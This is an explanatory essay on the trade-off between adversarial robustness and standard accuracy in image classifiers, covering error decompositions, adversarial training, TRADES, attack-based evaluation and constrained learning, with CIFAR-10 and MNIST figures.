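# Robustness and accuracy in classification: why each is a meaningful goal only with the other

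## Two kinds of error, and a classifier that never changes its answer

Classification means assigning each input one label from a fixed list, such as the kind of object a photograph shows. A classifier is any rule that does this. Today it is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, and its accuracy is the share of new inputs it labels correctly. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can make highly accurate networks mislabel inputs they would otherwise label correctly, and that an attacker can compute such changes. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and a classifier that withstands them is called robust. Researchers disagree about whether a classifier can be both very robust and very accurate, and the disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions of both properties.

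Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten equally large classes (cat, ship, truck and so on). Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A perturbation changes some or all of these numbers. Two measures of its size are common. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use.

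The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The usual l2 budget is 0.5, with colour values rescaled from 0 to 1. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, well over the l2 budget, while the l2 budget allows a single value to move by 127 steps if the others stay the same. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers set these budgets so that the true label should stay the same under every allowed change.

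### Standard, robust and boundary error

Let $f$ be a classifier, and let a random draw from the data give an input $x$ with true label $y$. The standard error is the probability that $f$ mislabels the input as it stands. The robust error is the probability that some allowed perturbation makes $f$ wrong:

$$R_{\text{std}}(f)=\Pr[f(x)\neq y]$$

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\Pr[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y]$$

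Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus these. The attacker is free to do nothing, that is, to choose $x'=x$. So every input that $f$ already gets wrong counts towards the robust error too. What remains of the robust error comes from inputs that $f$ gets right as they stand and wrong after some allowed change. Call their share the boundary error. No input can be in both groups, so the shares simply add:

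$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{std}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) state this decomposition in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, where they call standard error "natural error". The name of the last term comes from geometry. A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one or more per label, and a correctly classified input is open to attack when it lies within ε of its region's boundary. Robust error is never lower than standard error. The two are equal when ε is zero, and raising ε can increase robust error but never reduce it. The formula uses the original input's label as the correct label for the altered input. This is open to objection, because altering an input close to the true border between two classes may move it across.

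### A stable answer and a correct one

In this literature, "robust" can mean either that a classifier's answer does not change under any allowed perturbation (stability) or that its answer stays correct (low robust error). Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) separate the two in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They define a classifier's robustness radius at an input as the distance to the nearest input that receives a different label. This definition does not use the true label, so a classifier that labels a cat as a dog whatever the attacker does has a large robustness radius at that input. They define "astuteness" as the share of inputs on which a classifier is correct and has at least a given radius, and they argue that anyone who cares about both stability and correctness should measure it. Astuteness is the same as robust accuracy, apart from a technicality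 about perturbations of exactly the maximum size. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) uses the same two definitions and adds that astuteness at radius zero is plain accuracy.

Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, is perfectly stable. As Wang and colleagues observe, it is also the only kind of classifier that is stable at every conceivable input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) contains a short proof for inputs made of real numbers. If a classifier labels two inputs differently, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and at that point an arbitrarily small step is enough to flip it. The same conclusion holds for digital images, whose values come in whole steps, for any budget of at least 1/255, because one image can be turned into another by changing one value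 by one step at a time. The definitions above therefore count only inputs that the data actually produce. The unstable points between two images may be meaningless blends of a cat and a ship, where instability doesn't matter.

A constant classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a ship is right on the one tenth of images that show ships, so its standard error is 90%. Because no perturbation changes its answer, its boundary error is zero and its robust error is also 90%.

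Overall error rates are more misleading when the classes are unequal in size. If 99 files in 100 are harmless and one is malicious, a constant classifier that passes every file has a standard error and a robust error of only 1%, yet it catches no malicious files. A detector that catches 80% of the malicious files and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones does worse by both measures. In 10,000 files it misses 20 malicious ones and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones, so its standard error is 1.19%, and its robust error is at least that high. It is safer to compute the errors separately for each class, where the constant classifier has an error of 100% on malicious files, or at least to compare any reported error with that of a constant classifier on the same data.

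### An ordinarily trained network

The opposite extreme is a network whose developers never considered attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes one for reference in the last row of its CIFAR-10 table for perturbations of 8/255. The network has a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Its standard error is therefore 5.22%, its robust error 100% and its boundary error 94.78%. For every picture the network classifies correctly, some change of at most 8 steps per colour value makes it answer wrongly. Judged by robust error alone, the rule that calls everything a ship is better by ten percentage points.

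The weakness is specific to deliberate changes. In RobustBench's separate table for common corruptions, the kind of changes that occur without an attacker, the same network averages 73.46% accuracy.

Ordinary training can produce a classifier that is accurate but easy to defeat because it is designed to lower the error on unaltered examples. Its objective rewards the use of any feature that helps predict the label and does not penalise features for being easy to alter. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that even a feature very slightly correlated with the label is useful to a standard classifier, which can combine a great many such features.

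*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs a case in which each input consists of $n$ numbers, each biased very slightly towards the label. Their sum lies near $+0.01n$ for one class and near $-0.01n$ for the other, so its sign is an almost perfect classifier. An attacker who may shift each number by one half can shift the sum by $0.5n$, fifty times its distance from zero. Random noise of the same size does little harm, because the shifts mostly cancel. With a million numbers, the sum lies around 10,000 from zero, random shifts of one half in either direction typically move it by about 500, and coordinated ones move it by 500,000. This is at least the same pattern as in the undefended network, which copes tolerably with corruption but fails completely under attack.

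It is less certain how much of the behaviour of real networks this explains. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the effect in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The ordinarily trained classifier gave weight to weakly predictive pixels, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose predictive power was below a certain threshold. A deep network that classifies photographs uses far more complicated features, which nobody can list in this way, so for such networks the explanation is a plausible inference from simpler cases.

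### Adversarial training

If the trouble is that ordinary training never meets an attacker, the obvious remedy is to put one into the training loop. That is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a minimisation over the network's parameters $\theta$ with a maximisation inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

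Here $L$ is a loss, a smooth stand-in for error that the training procedure uses to decide in which direction to adjust the parameters. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. For each training picture, the procedure starts from a random point within the budget, computes how the loss responds to each colour value, moves every value one step in the direction that increases the loss, and brings the result back within the budget if necessary. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, Mądry and colleagues took seven of these steps, each of size 2. This search, called projected gradient descent, finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. The network then updates its parameters on the perturbed pictures instead of the originals. Each round of training takes several times as much computation as it would without the search.

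The resulting network had a standard accuracy of 87.3% and classified 45.8% of the test pictures correctly under a twenty-step version of the attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore made the network much more robust but lowered its standard accuracy by about eight points. Later methods have improved both figures, though *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds no robust model among 186 that matches the best undefended one in standard accuracy.

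### What attacks and certificates can establish

The 45.8% above is the accuracy that remained after a particular attack. It is not quite the robust accuracy, which concerns all allowed perturbations, and there are far too many of those to try. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. When an attack succeeds on an input, that settles the matter for the input. When it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Testing by attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is only as good as the attack. (The undefended network's 0.0% is the one result that needs no such caution, since the true figure cannot be lower.)

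The overstatement can be large, so a figure for accuracy under attack is more trustworthy the harder capable people have tried to lower it. One defence in the RobustBench table, which changes the units inside the network so that only the strongest few respond, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard battery of four attacks, reduced that to 18.50%. Thirty restarts of one of these attacks, which does not use the network's gradients, reduced it to 7.40%. By contrast, the leaderboard's entry for the method of Mądry and colleagues is 44.04%, close to what they reported.

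A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer on a given input. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. An input without a certificate may still be robust, because the proof technique may be too crude to show it. According to Croce and colleagues, certificates often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind. For networks that were, the lower bound can come close to the upper bound found by attacks. For example, a small five-layer network on the leaderboard, with a standard accuracy of 44.73%, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and still classifies 32.64% of the pictures correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points.

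A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, but not that the answer is right. One can certify a constant classifier on every input, at every perturbation budget, with a one-sentence proof.

### Why robust error alone will not do as the goal

Robust error is never below standard error, so a classifier with a robust error of 2% has a standard error of at most 2%. Asking for both may therefore seem redundant, since one could minimise robust error alone and rely on it to limit standard error.

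That works if robust error can get close to zero. If the lowest attainable robust error is 45%, reaching it guarantees only that standard error is at most 45%. One classifier might reach it with 5% standard error and 40% boundary error, and another with 45% standard error and no boundary error. The first is much better for a user who meets an attacker only occasionally, but minimising robust error gives no reason to prefer it.

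The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible standard error. It is defined from the full data distribution and gives each input its most probable label. With two labels, it outputs 1 wherever the probability of label 1 is at least one half. If blurry pictures of a certain kind show a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the Bayes classifier labels them all "cat" and is wrong on 30% of them, and no classifier given only the picture can do better. The Bayes classifier chooses the label for each input separately, but minimizing robust error doesn't allow this, because the label at one input also affects the robust error at every neighbour within the budget. The Bayes classifier is stable at an input when the same label remains the most probable throughout the surrounding ball, which its definition does not guarantee. Its definition also doesn't specify a label for inputs that never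 occur in the data, which an attacker may use. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) defines a separate optimum, the classifier with the greatest astuteness at radius $r$, which coincides with the Bayes classifier when $r$ is zero.

That separate optimum is sometimes a constant classifier. The clearest case is a budget of 255/255 on CIFAR-10, which allows the attacker to replace any picture with any other. A classifier that uses at least two labels then has a robust error of 100%, because whatever the true label is, the attacker can substitute a picture that gets a different one. A classifier that labels everything a ship has a robust error of only 90%. Minimising robust error therefore selects one of the ten constant classifiers over every classifier whose answer depends on the picture. Something similar happens once the budget exceeds half the range, because, as Mądry and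 colleagues note, the attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey. Whatever label the classifier gives to grey is wrong for nine tenths of the pictures, so no classifier can have a robust error below 90%, and a constant classifier has exactly 90%.

Researchers have trained networks even at these absurd budgets. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 127/255 and at 255/255, and its test accuracy never rose above 10%. No classifier has a robust error below 90% at 255/255, so the result there was not a failure of training. The budget does not always have to be large compared with the picture for a constant classifier to have the lowest robust error. Zhang and colleagues construct data in narrow alternating stripes on which this happens at a budget only as wide as a stripe.

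Training can also collapse to a constant answer when better classifiers exist. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could end up predicting one fixed class under adversarial training, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove that for linear models there is a perturbation budget above which setting all weights to zero, which gives a constant classifier, minimises the adversarial loss. Their proof does not extend to deep networks, but they describe a related failure in narrow ones trained with large budgets. All the units in one layer become inactive, so later layers receive no information from the input and the output stays constant from then on. Raising the budget gradually during training made this failure less of a problem.

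In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023), networks trained on three CIFAR-10 classes at larger budgets also did no better than random guessing, and wider networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training stops making progress on CIFAR-10 above about 16/255, but that an extended version of the procedure can train networks at those budgets. A collapsed network is therefore weak evidence about the data, because the budget may have been too large for any classifier, or training may have failed to find a classifier that works. At 8/255, good networks lose accuracy without collapsing, and that loss may have either cause.

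## Measuring both errors together

Minimising robust error alone can select a constant classifier, and minimising standard error alone can select one that fails under every attack. A measure that covers both needs a reference point. The obvious one is the best standard error, since no classifier can have a robust error below it. Zhang and colleagues accordingly judge a classifier $f$ by the difference

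$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{std}}$$

where $R^*_{\text{std}}$ is the standard error of the Bayes classifier. The difference is zero only if $f$ is as accurate as the data permit and also loses nothing under attack.

### Two ways to divide the difference

Zhang and colleagues divide it into the standard error that $f$ has in excess of the best, plus the boundary error:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{std}}=\big[R_{\text{std}}(f)-R^*_{\text{std}}\big]+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

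This shows what kind of mistake the classifier makes. It doesn't show whether anyone could have avoided the mistake. For that, one needs the best robust error $R^*_{\text{rob}}$, the lowest that any classifier can reach on the same data with the same budget:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{std}}=\big[R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{rob}}\big]+\big[R^*_{\text{rob}}-R^*_{\text{std}}\big]$$

The first bracket is the shortfall of $f$, which better training might remove. The second is a gap that depends only on the data and the budget, so training cannot reduce it.

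*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Inputs lie uniformly between −1 and 1, and the label is "positive" with probability 3/4 above zero and 1/4 below. The Bayes classifier predicts "positive" above zero and "negative" below, and has a standard error of 25%. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can flip the prediction on every input within 0.2 of the threshold, which is a fifth of all inputs. The classifier gets three quarters of these right without an attack, so its boundary error is 15% and its robust error is 40%. Frank shows that no classifier has a lower robust error at this budget. The table compares the Bayes classifier with one whose threshold is at 0.2 and with a constant classifier, and gives both divisions in percentage points.

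| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Excess standard error + boundary error | Shortfall + gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 25% | 40% | 0 + 15 | 0 + 15 |
| Threshold at 0.2 | 30% | 40% | 5 + 10 | 0 + 15 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 25 + 0 | 10 + 15 |

Moving the threshold to 0.2 raises standard error by five points without improving robust error. In another of Frank's examples, a tenth of the inputs have a rare label and lie together in the middle of the range. At a budget of 1/8, a constant classifier that ignores the rare label has a standard error and a robust error of 10%. A classifier that assigns the rare label only to the innermost part of the range ties with it for the best robust error, but has a standard error of only 5%. Frank concludes that choosing deliberately among the classifiers with the best robust error can reduce the conflict between robustness and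 accuracy.

For photographs, nobody knows either optimum exactly. Frank cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with 71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and another with over 99% standard accuracy. The best standard error is therefore roughly 1% or less, and the first classifier's robust error is at least about 28 points higher. Much of the dispute is about how to divide those 28 points between gap and shortfall. New training methods and more data should help if the points are mostly shortfall, but will hardly help if they are mostly gap.

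### The frontier, and three questions about it

Each classifier has a pair of errors, which one can plot as a point with standard error along the horizontal axis and robust error along the vertical. The frontier gives the lowest robust error attainable at each permitted level of standard error:

$$F(s)=\min\{R_{\text{rob}}(f): R_{\text{std}}(f)\le s\}$$

The frontier never rises as $s$ grows, because permitting more standard error only adds candidates, and it stays flat once it reaches the best robust error. If a classifier lies above the frontier, one of its errors can be reduced without increasing the other. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) computes the corresponding curve for predicting a number instead of a label, and describes it as a limit on any algorithm, even one with infinite data and computing power.

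Writers on the subject use "trade-off" for several different things, and it helps to keep three questions apart:

- Is the best robust error higher than the best standard error?
- Can one classifier attain both optima, or does each need its own?
- Where each needs its own, how fast does one error rise along the frontier as the other falls?

If the best standard error and the best robust error are equal, one classifier attains both. A classifier's standard error is never higher than its robust error, so any classifier with the best robust error is also a Bayes classifier. One classifier can also attain both when the two optima differ. In Frank's first example, the best robust error is 15 points above the best standard error, yet the threshold at zero attains both, so there is no tradeoff. A large gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that robustness requires giving up accuracy.

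In simple models of data, whether one classifier can achieve both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy depends on the setting. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that one classifier can achieve both when perturbations are measured in the l2 norm. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues find that, in their model, one classifier can achieve both when the classes are equally common but not otherwise.

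Even when no single classifier minimizes both errors, the best robust classifier may have only slightly higher standard error than the Bayes classifier. Frank proves a bound for inputs on a line. Suppose the two classifiers each answer "positive" on $M$ intervals, and matching endpoints are at most ε apart. Then their standard errors differ by at most $4\varepsilon MK$, where $K$ is the highest density that either class reaches. This difference is very small when there are few intervals and ε is small. The bound doesn't apply when the best robust classifier drops intervals altogether, and the standard errors can then differ by as much as 1/2.

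### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues construct such a case. Inputs lie uniformly between 0 and 1. The interval consists of an even number of stripes, each of width ε, and the true label alternates between negative and positive from one stripe to the next, starting with negative. The budget is also ε.

The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its standard error is 0%. But every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can always cause an error, and the robust error is 100%. A constant classifier is wrong on half the stripes, and the attacker can't change its output, so its standard and robust errors are both 50%.

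What lies between these two? Suppose a classifier gets some input $x$ right under every allowed perturbation. The attacker could move $x$ to $x+\varepsilon$, so the classifier must give the label of $x$ there too. But $x+\varepsilon$ is in the next stripe, where the true label is the opposite one, and the classifier therefore gets $x+\varepsilon$ wrong even when nobody attacks. Every securely classified input has a misclassified partner one stripe to the right. Only inputs in the last stripe lack one, because for them $x+\varepsilon$ falls outside the interval. Shifting a set of points leaves its length unchanged, so the misclassified share is at least the secure share less the width of that last stripe:

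$$R_{\text{std}}\ge(1-R_{\text{rob}})-\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R_{\text{rob}}\ge 1-R_{\text{std}}-\varepsilon$$

With an even number of stripes, the edge term disappears because we can pair the first stripe with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. By the same argument, a secure input in either stripe of a pair has a misclassified partner in the other, so $R_{\text{rob}}\ge 1-R_{\text{std}}$. Since robust error is also at least standard error, robust error is at least 50%.

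Classifiers that follow the stripes on part of the interval and stay constant on the rest reach this limit. With ten stripes, for example, a classifier might answer "negative" on the first four and follow the stripes on the other six. It is wrong on the second and fourth stripes, so its standard error is 20%. Its correct answers on the first and third are secure, because everything within the attacker's reach also gets the answer "negative". The attacker can flip its answers on the other six, which brings the robust error to 80%. As the classifier follows fewer stripes, its standard error rises from 0% to 50% and its robust error falls by the same amount, from 100% to 50%.

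In this example, the best robust error is 50 points above the best standard error, no classifier achieves both, and each point of robust error removed adds a point of standard error. The severity of the conflict depends on the budget as well as the stripes. With ten stripes of width 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, the attacker can flip only the inputs within 0.01 of one of the nine borders. The Bayes classifier then has a robust error of 18%, far better than a constant classifier. The example proves that a severe conflict is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one for photographs at a budget of 8/255.

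### How often the attacker comes

Zhang and colleagues remark that in practice one may want to weight the two parts of robust error differently. The weight has a concrete meaning if an attacker perturbs a random share $q$ of the inputs, always finds a successful perturbation where one exists, and leaves the rest alone. The expected error is then

$$(1-q)\,R_{\text{std}}+q\,R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{std}}+q\,R_{\text{bdy}}$$

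Standard error counts in full because those mistakes happen with or without an attack, while boundary error is weighted by $q$, the frequency of attacks. The formula gives standard error at $q=0$ and robust error at $q=1$.

On the stripes, when a fraction $q$ of the inputs is under attack, the Bayes classifier has an expected error of $q$ and the constant classifier has an expected error of 1/2. No mixed classifier has a lower expected error than both of these. A classifier on the frontier with standard error $s$ has an expected error of $q+s(1-2q)$, which is lowest at $s=0$ (the Bayes classifier) when $q<1/2$ and at $s=1/2$ (the constant classifier) when $q>1/2$. At $q=1/2$, every classifier on the frontier has the same expected error.

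The same arithmetic works for real networks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with a standard accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Its standard error is thus 12.86% and its boundary error 43.10%, against 5.22% and 94.78% for the undefended network on RobustBench. The two have equal expected error at a $q$ of about 15%. If fewer inputs than that are under attack, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall. (The true break-even point may be higher, because a stronger attack could still raise the robust network's boundary error.)

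This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that $q$ is constant. Neither assumption is safe when an attacker has something to gain. Someone trying to get malicious files past a detector will send more of them if they get through, so deploying the undefended classifier may itself raise $q$. The formula is better suited to disturbances that occur at a known rate than to a determined attacker.

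### TRADES

Training can't minimise the error rates efficiently, because they jump when a classifier's answer changes and are flat everywhere else. It needs a smooth substitute. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, uses one they derived by splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error.

Consider two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The network outputs a number $f(x)$ whose sign is its answer and whose size is its confidence. The product $f(x)y$ is positive when the answer is right. A surrogate loss φ is a function of this product that is small for confident right answers and large for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues require φ to be "classification-calibrated": wherever one label is more probable than the other, siding with the less probable one must cost strictly more expected loss than the best choice does. Without that condition, minimising the loss need not lead to the Bayes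 classifier. Their main theorem then states that, for any data distribution and any $\lambda>0$,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{std}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

$R_\phi(f)$ is the expected surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, and $R^*_\phi$ is its minimum. The function ψ, which depends only on φ, converts excess loss into excess error. For the hinge loss, a common choice of φ, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$.

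The first term on the right bounds one part of the difference, the excess standard error, by a known result about calibrated losses. The second bounds the other part, the boundary error. If an attacker can flip the answer at $x$, then the product $f(x')f(x)$ falls to zero somewhere within the budget, and the theorem requires φ to be at least 1 there. Each vulnerable input therefore adds at least 1 to the quantity being averaged.

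A second theorem shows that nobody can improve the bound in general, because for every size of the difference, some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to the bound. It may still be loose for a particular data set. Zhang and colleagues checked it on handwritten ones and threes and found the two sides 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points apart. The robust errors were only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the true value, although they regard the gap as very small.

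For training, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second compares the network's output at $x$ with its output at the worst $x'$ the search can find. It doesn't use the true label, so it rewards stability, in the previous section's sense, regardless of correctness. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't separate the two, since it compares the output at the perturbed input directly with the true label. With more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss (usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) in both terms and multiply the second by $1/\lambda$.

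As λ grows without limit, stability stops mattering, and on the stripes the solution tends to the Bayes classifier. As λ approaches zero, only stability matters, and the solution tends to the constant classifier. In between, $1/\lambda$ acts as a weight on something like boundary error. It differs from the attack frequency $q$ because the two terms measure losses, not shares of inputs. While $q$ can't exceed 1, Zhang and colleagues often set $1/\lambda$ to 6.

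They trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 at ten settings and attacked each result with twenty gradient steps, at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Six of the settings give the picture:

| $1/\lambda$ | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

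The trade-off gets much worse at higher settings. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered standard accuracy by 1.75 points and raised accuracy under attack by over 11. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by 1.18 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.39. By the attack-frequency formula, the first step improves overall accuracy if more than about 14% of inputs are under attack, and the last only if more than about 75% are. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify, going from the lowest setting to the highest with a budget of 0.1 lowered standard accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack by four and a half points.

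The table gives a curve of what one method achieved with one network. The frontier for CIFAR-10 lies somewhere on or below that curve in terms of error. For example, with a larger network and $1/\lambda=1$, Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, had 88.64% standard accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under the twenty-step attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% standard accuracy and 47.04% under the same attack. TRADES did better on both measures, so the earlier network was not on the frontier and part of its robust error was shortfall.

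With $1/\lambda=6$, the larger network reached 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.43% accuracy under a thousand-step attack, an outstanding result at the time. Zhang and colleagues also used the method to win the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, against about 2,000 submissions. Later tests with AutoAttack lowered the 56.43% to 53.08%, and the MNIST result from 95.60% to about 92.8%. These drops were moderate compared with others in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, where 13 of 49 models lost more than ten points. The network of Mądry and colleagues also lost three points, so TRADES still led it by about nine.

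*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports repeated TRADES training runs on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with only the random seed changed. One run kept 24.4% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which is a normal difference. Another kept 28.7% under the gradient attack but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The second network's loss had become so rugged around the inputs that gradients no longer helped the attacker, while an attack that ignores gradients worked well. Small weights on the stability term made this more likely. With $1/\lambda=1$ it happened in all ten runs at every batch size and learning rate tested, and with $1/\lambda=6$ in at most one run in ten.

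This failure may also affect the table above, because Zhang and colleagues tested those networks only with gradient attacks and trained them with a batch size and learning rate at which Li and colleagues saw the failure. CIFAR-10 seems less prone to it than CIFAR-100, but the accuracies under attack in the first rows may still be too high. If they are, putting a little more weight on stability improved accuracy under attack by more than the table shows.

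Even with better attacks and tuning, the left side of the theorem's inequality can never fall below the gap between the two optima, so when that gap is large, making the right side small is not the same as approaching the best robust error. Ordinary adversarial training instead replaces the robust error directly with a convex surrogate. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves, for two classes and smoothly spread data, that driving such a surrogate to its minimum reliably drives robust error to its minimum only if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. In Frank's first example it is not unique at any budget above zero, because a range of thresholds tie up to a budget of 1/3 and the two constant classifiers tie beyond that.

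TRADES is still widely used as a baseline, and researchers are still trying to improve on its compromise between robustness and accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that weakening the perturbations for training images close to the decision boundary hardly changed a network's robustness but could improve its standard accuracy. If one error can be reduced without increasing the other, the original network had not reached the frontier.

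### A penalty or a constraint

TRADES is a penalty method that adds the two goals together with a fixed weight. The alternative is to put a limit on one error and minimise the other, which is how the frontier is defined. The two approaches can give quite different classifiers.

Suppose someone working with the striped data can tolerate a standard error of at most 20%. The best classifier for them is the one described earlier, with a robust error of 80%, but no choice of weight singles it out. Minimising the weighted sum gives the Bayes classifier for any $q$ below one half and the constant classifier for any $q$ above it, and at one half the two tie. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the general rule in *Position*. Minimising a fixed weighted sum can reach only those points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the curve one would get by stretching a string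 tight underneath it, so no weight reaches the parts of the curve above the string. In their example, one minimises $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit. The solution lies between the two ends of the range, but the weighted sum is smallest at both ends when the weight is 1 and at only one of them for any other weight.

They also object on practical grounds that finding a suitable weight takes repeated training runs, because setting a weight doesn't directly specify the desired outcome. It took seven runs in a case they reproduce, where half of a network's parameters had to be set to zero. Lowering the weight also relaxes the requirement, though it may look like routine tuning.

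That argument is convincing where there is a real requirement. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weighted sum may be better for a soft preference. If an attacker perturbs a known share of inputs and all mistakes are equally bad, one should minimise the weighted sum, and an extreme classifier is the right choice on the stripes.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, apply the constrained approach to robustness. They look for the network with the lowest loss under attack among those whose loss on unaltered inputs is at most a chosen level ρ:

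$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\le\rho$$

Their algorithm still adds the two losses together, but the weight on the standard loss changes during training. It starts at zero, grows while the standard loss is above ρ, and shrinks once the loss is below ρ. The network mostly learns to be accurate early in training, and the robust loss dominates later as the weight falls.

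The theoretical advantage concerns new data. For a fixed penalty, classical learning theory limits how much worse the weighted sum can be on new data than on the training examples. It doesn't limit either term separately, so one error may get much worse even if the sum does not. Robey and colleagues prove that their approach controls both errors. With high probability, the value it computes is close to the best constrained loss, and at least one of the networks that solve its final weighted problem has a standard loss on new data only slightly above ρ. They assume that the loss is convex in the network's outputs, that some network has a standard loss below ρ by a margin, and that averages over the training set are close to the true averages for both losses. They also assume that the available networks are varied enough to approximate a blend of any two of them, which helps smooth out the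 bulges that make a fixed weight fail.

This does not guarantee how any particular network will perform, for two reasons. First, the theorem concerns exact solutions, while training a deep network finds approximate ones, using an attack that may miss the worst perturbation. Second, the theorem limits loss instead of error. With cross-entropy and natural logarithms, a mislabelled picture has a loss of at least 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability of one half or less. A limit of 0.5 on the average loss therefore guarantees a standard error of at most 72%, and a limit of 0.8 guarantees nothing about the error. Setting the level may still need trial and error. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), an earlier application of the idea, reports choosing its constraint levels that way to reach particular accuracies under attack.

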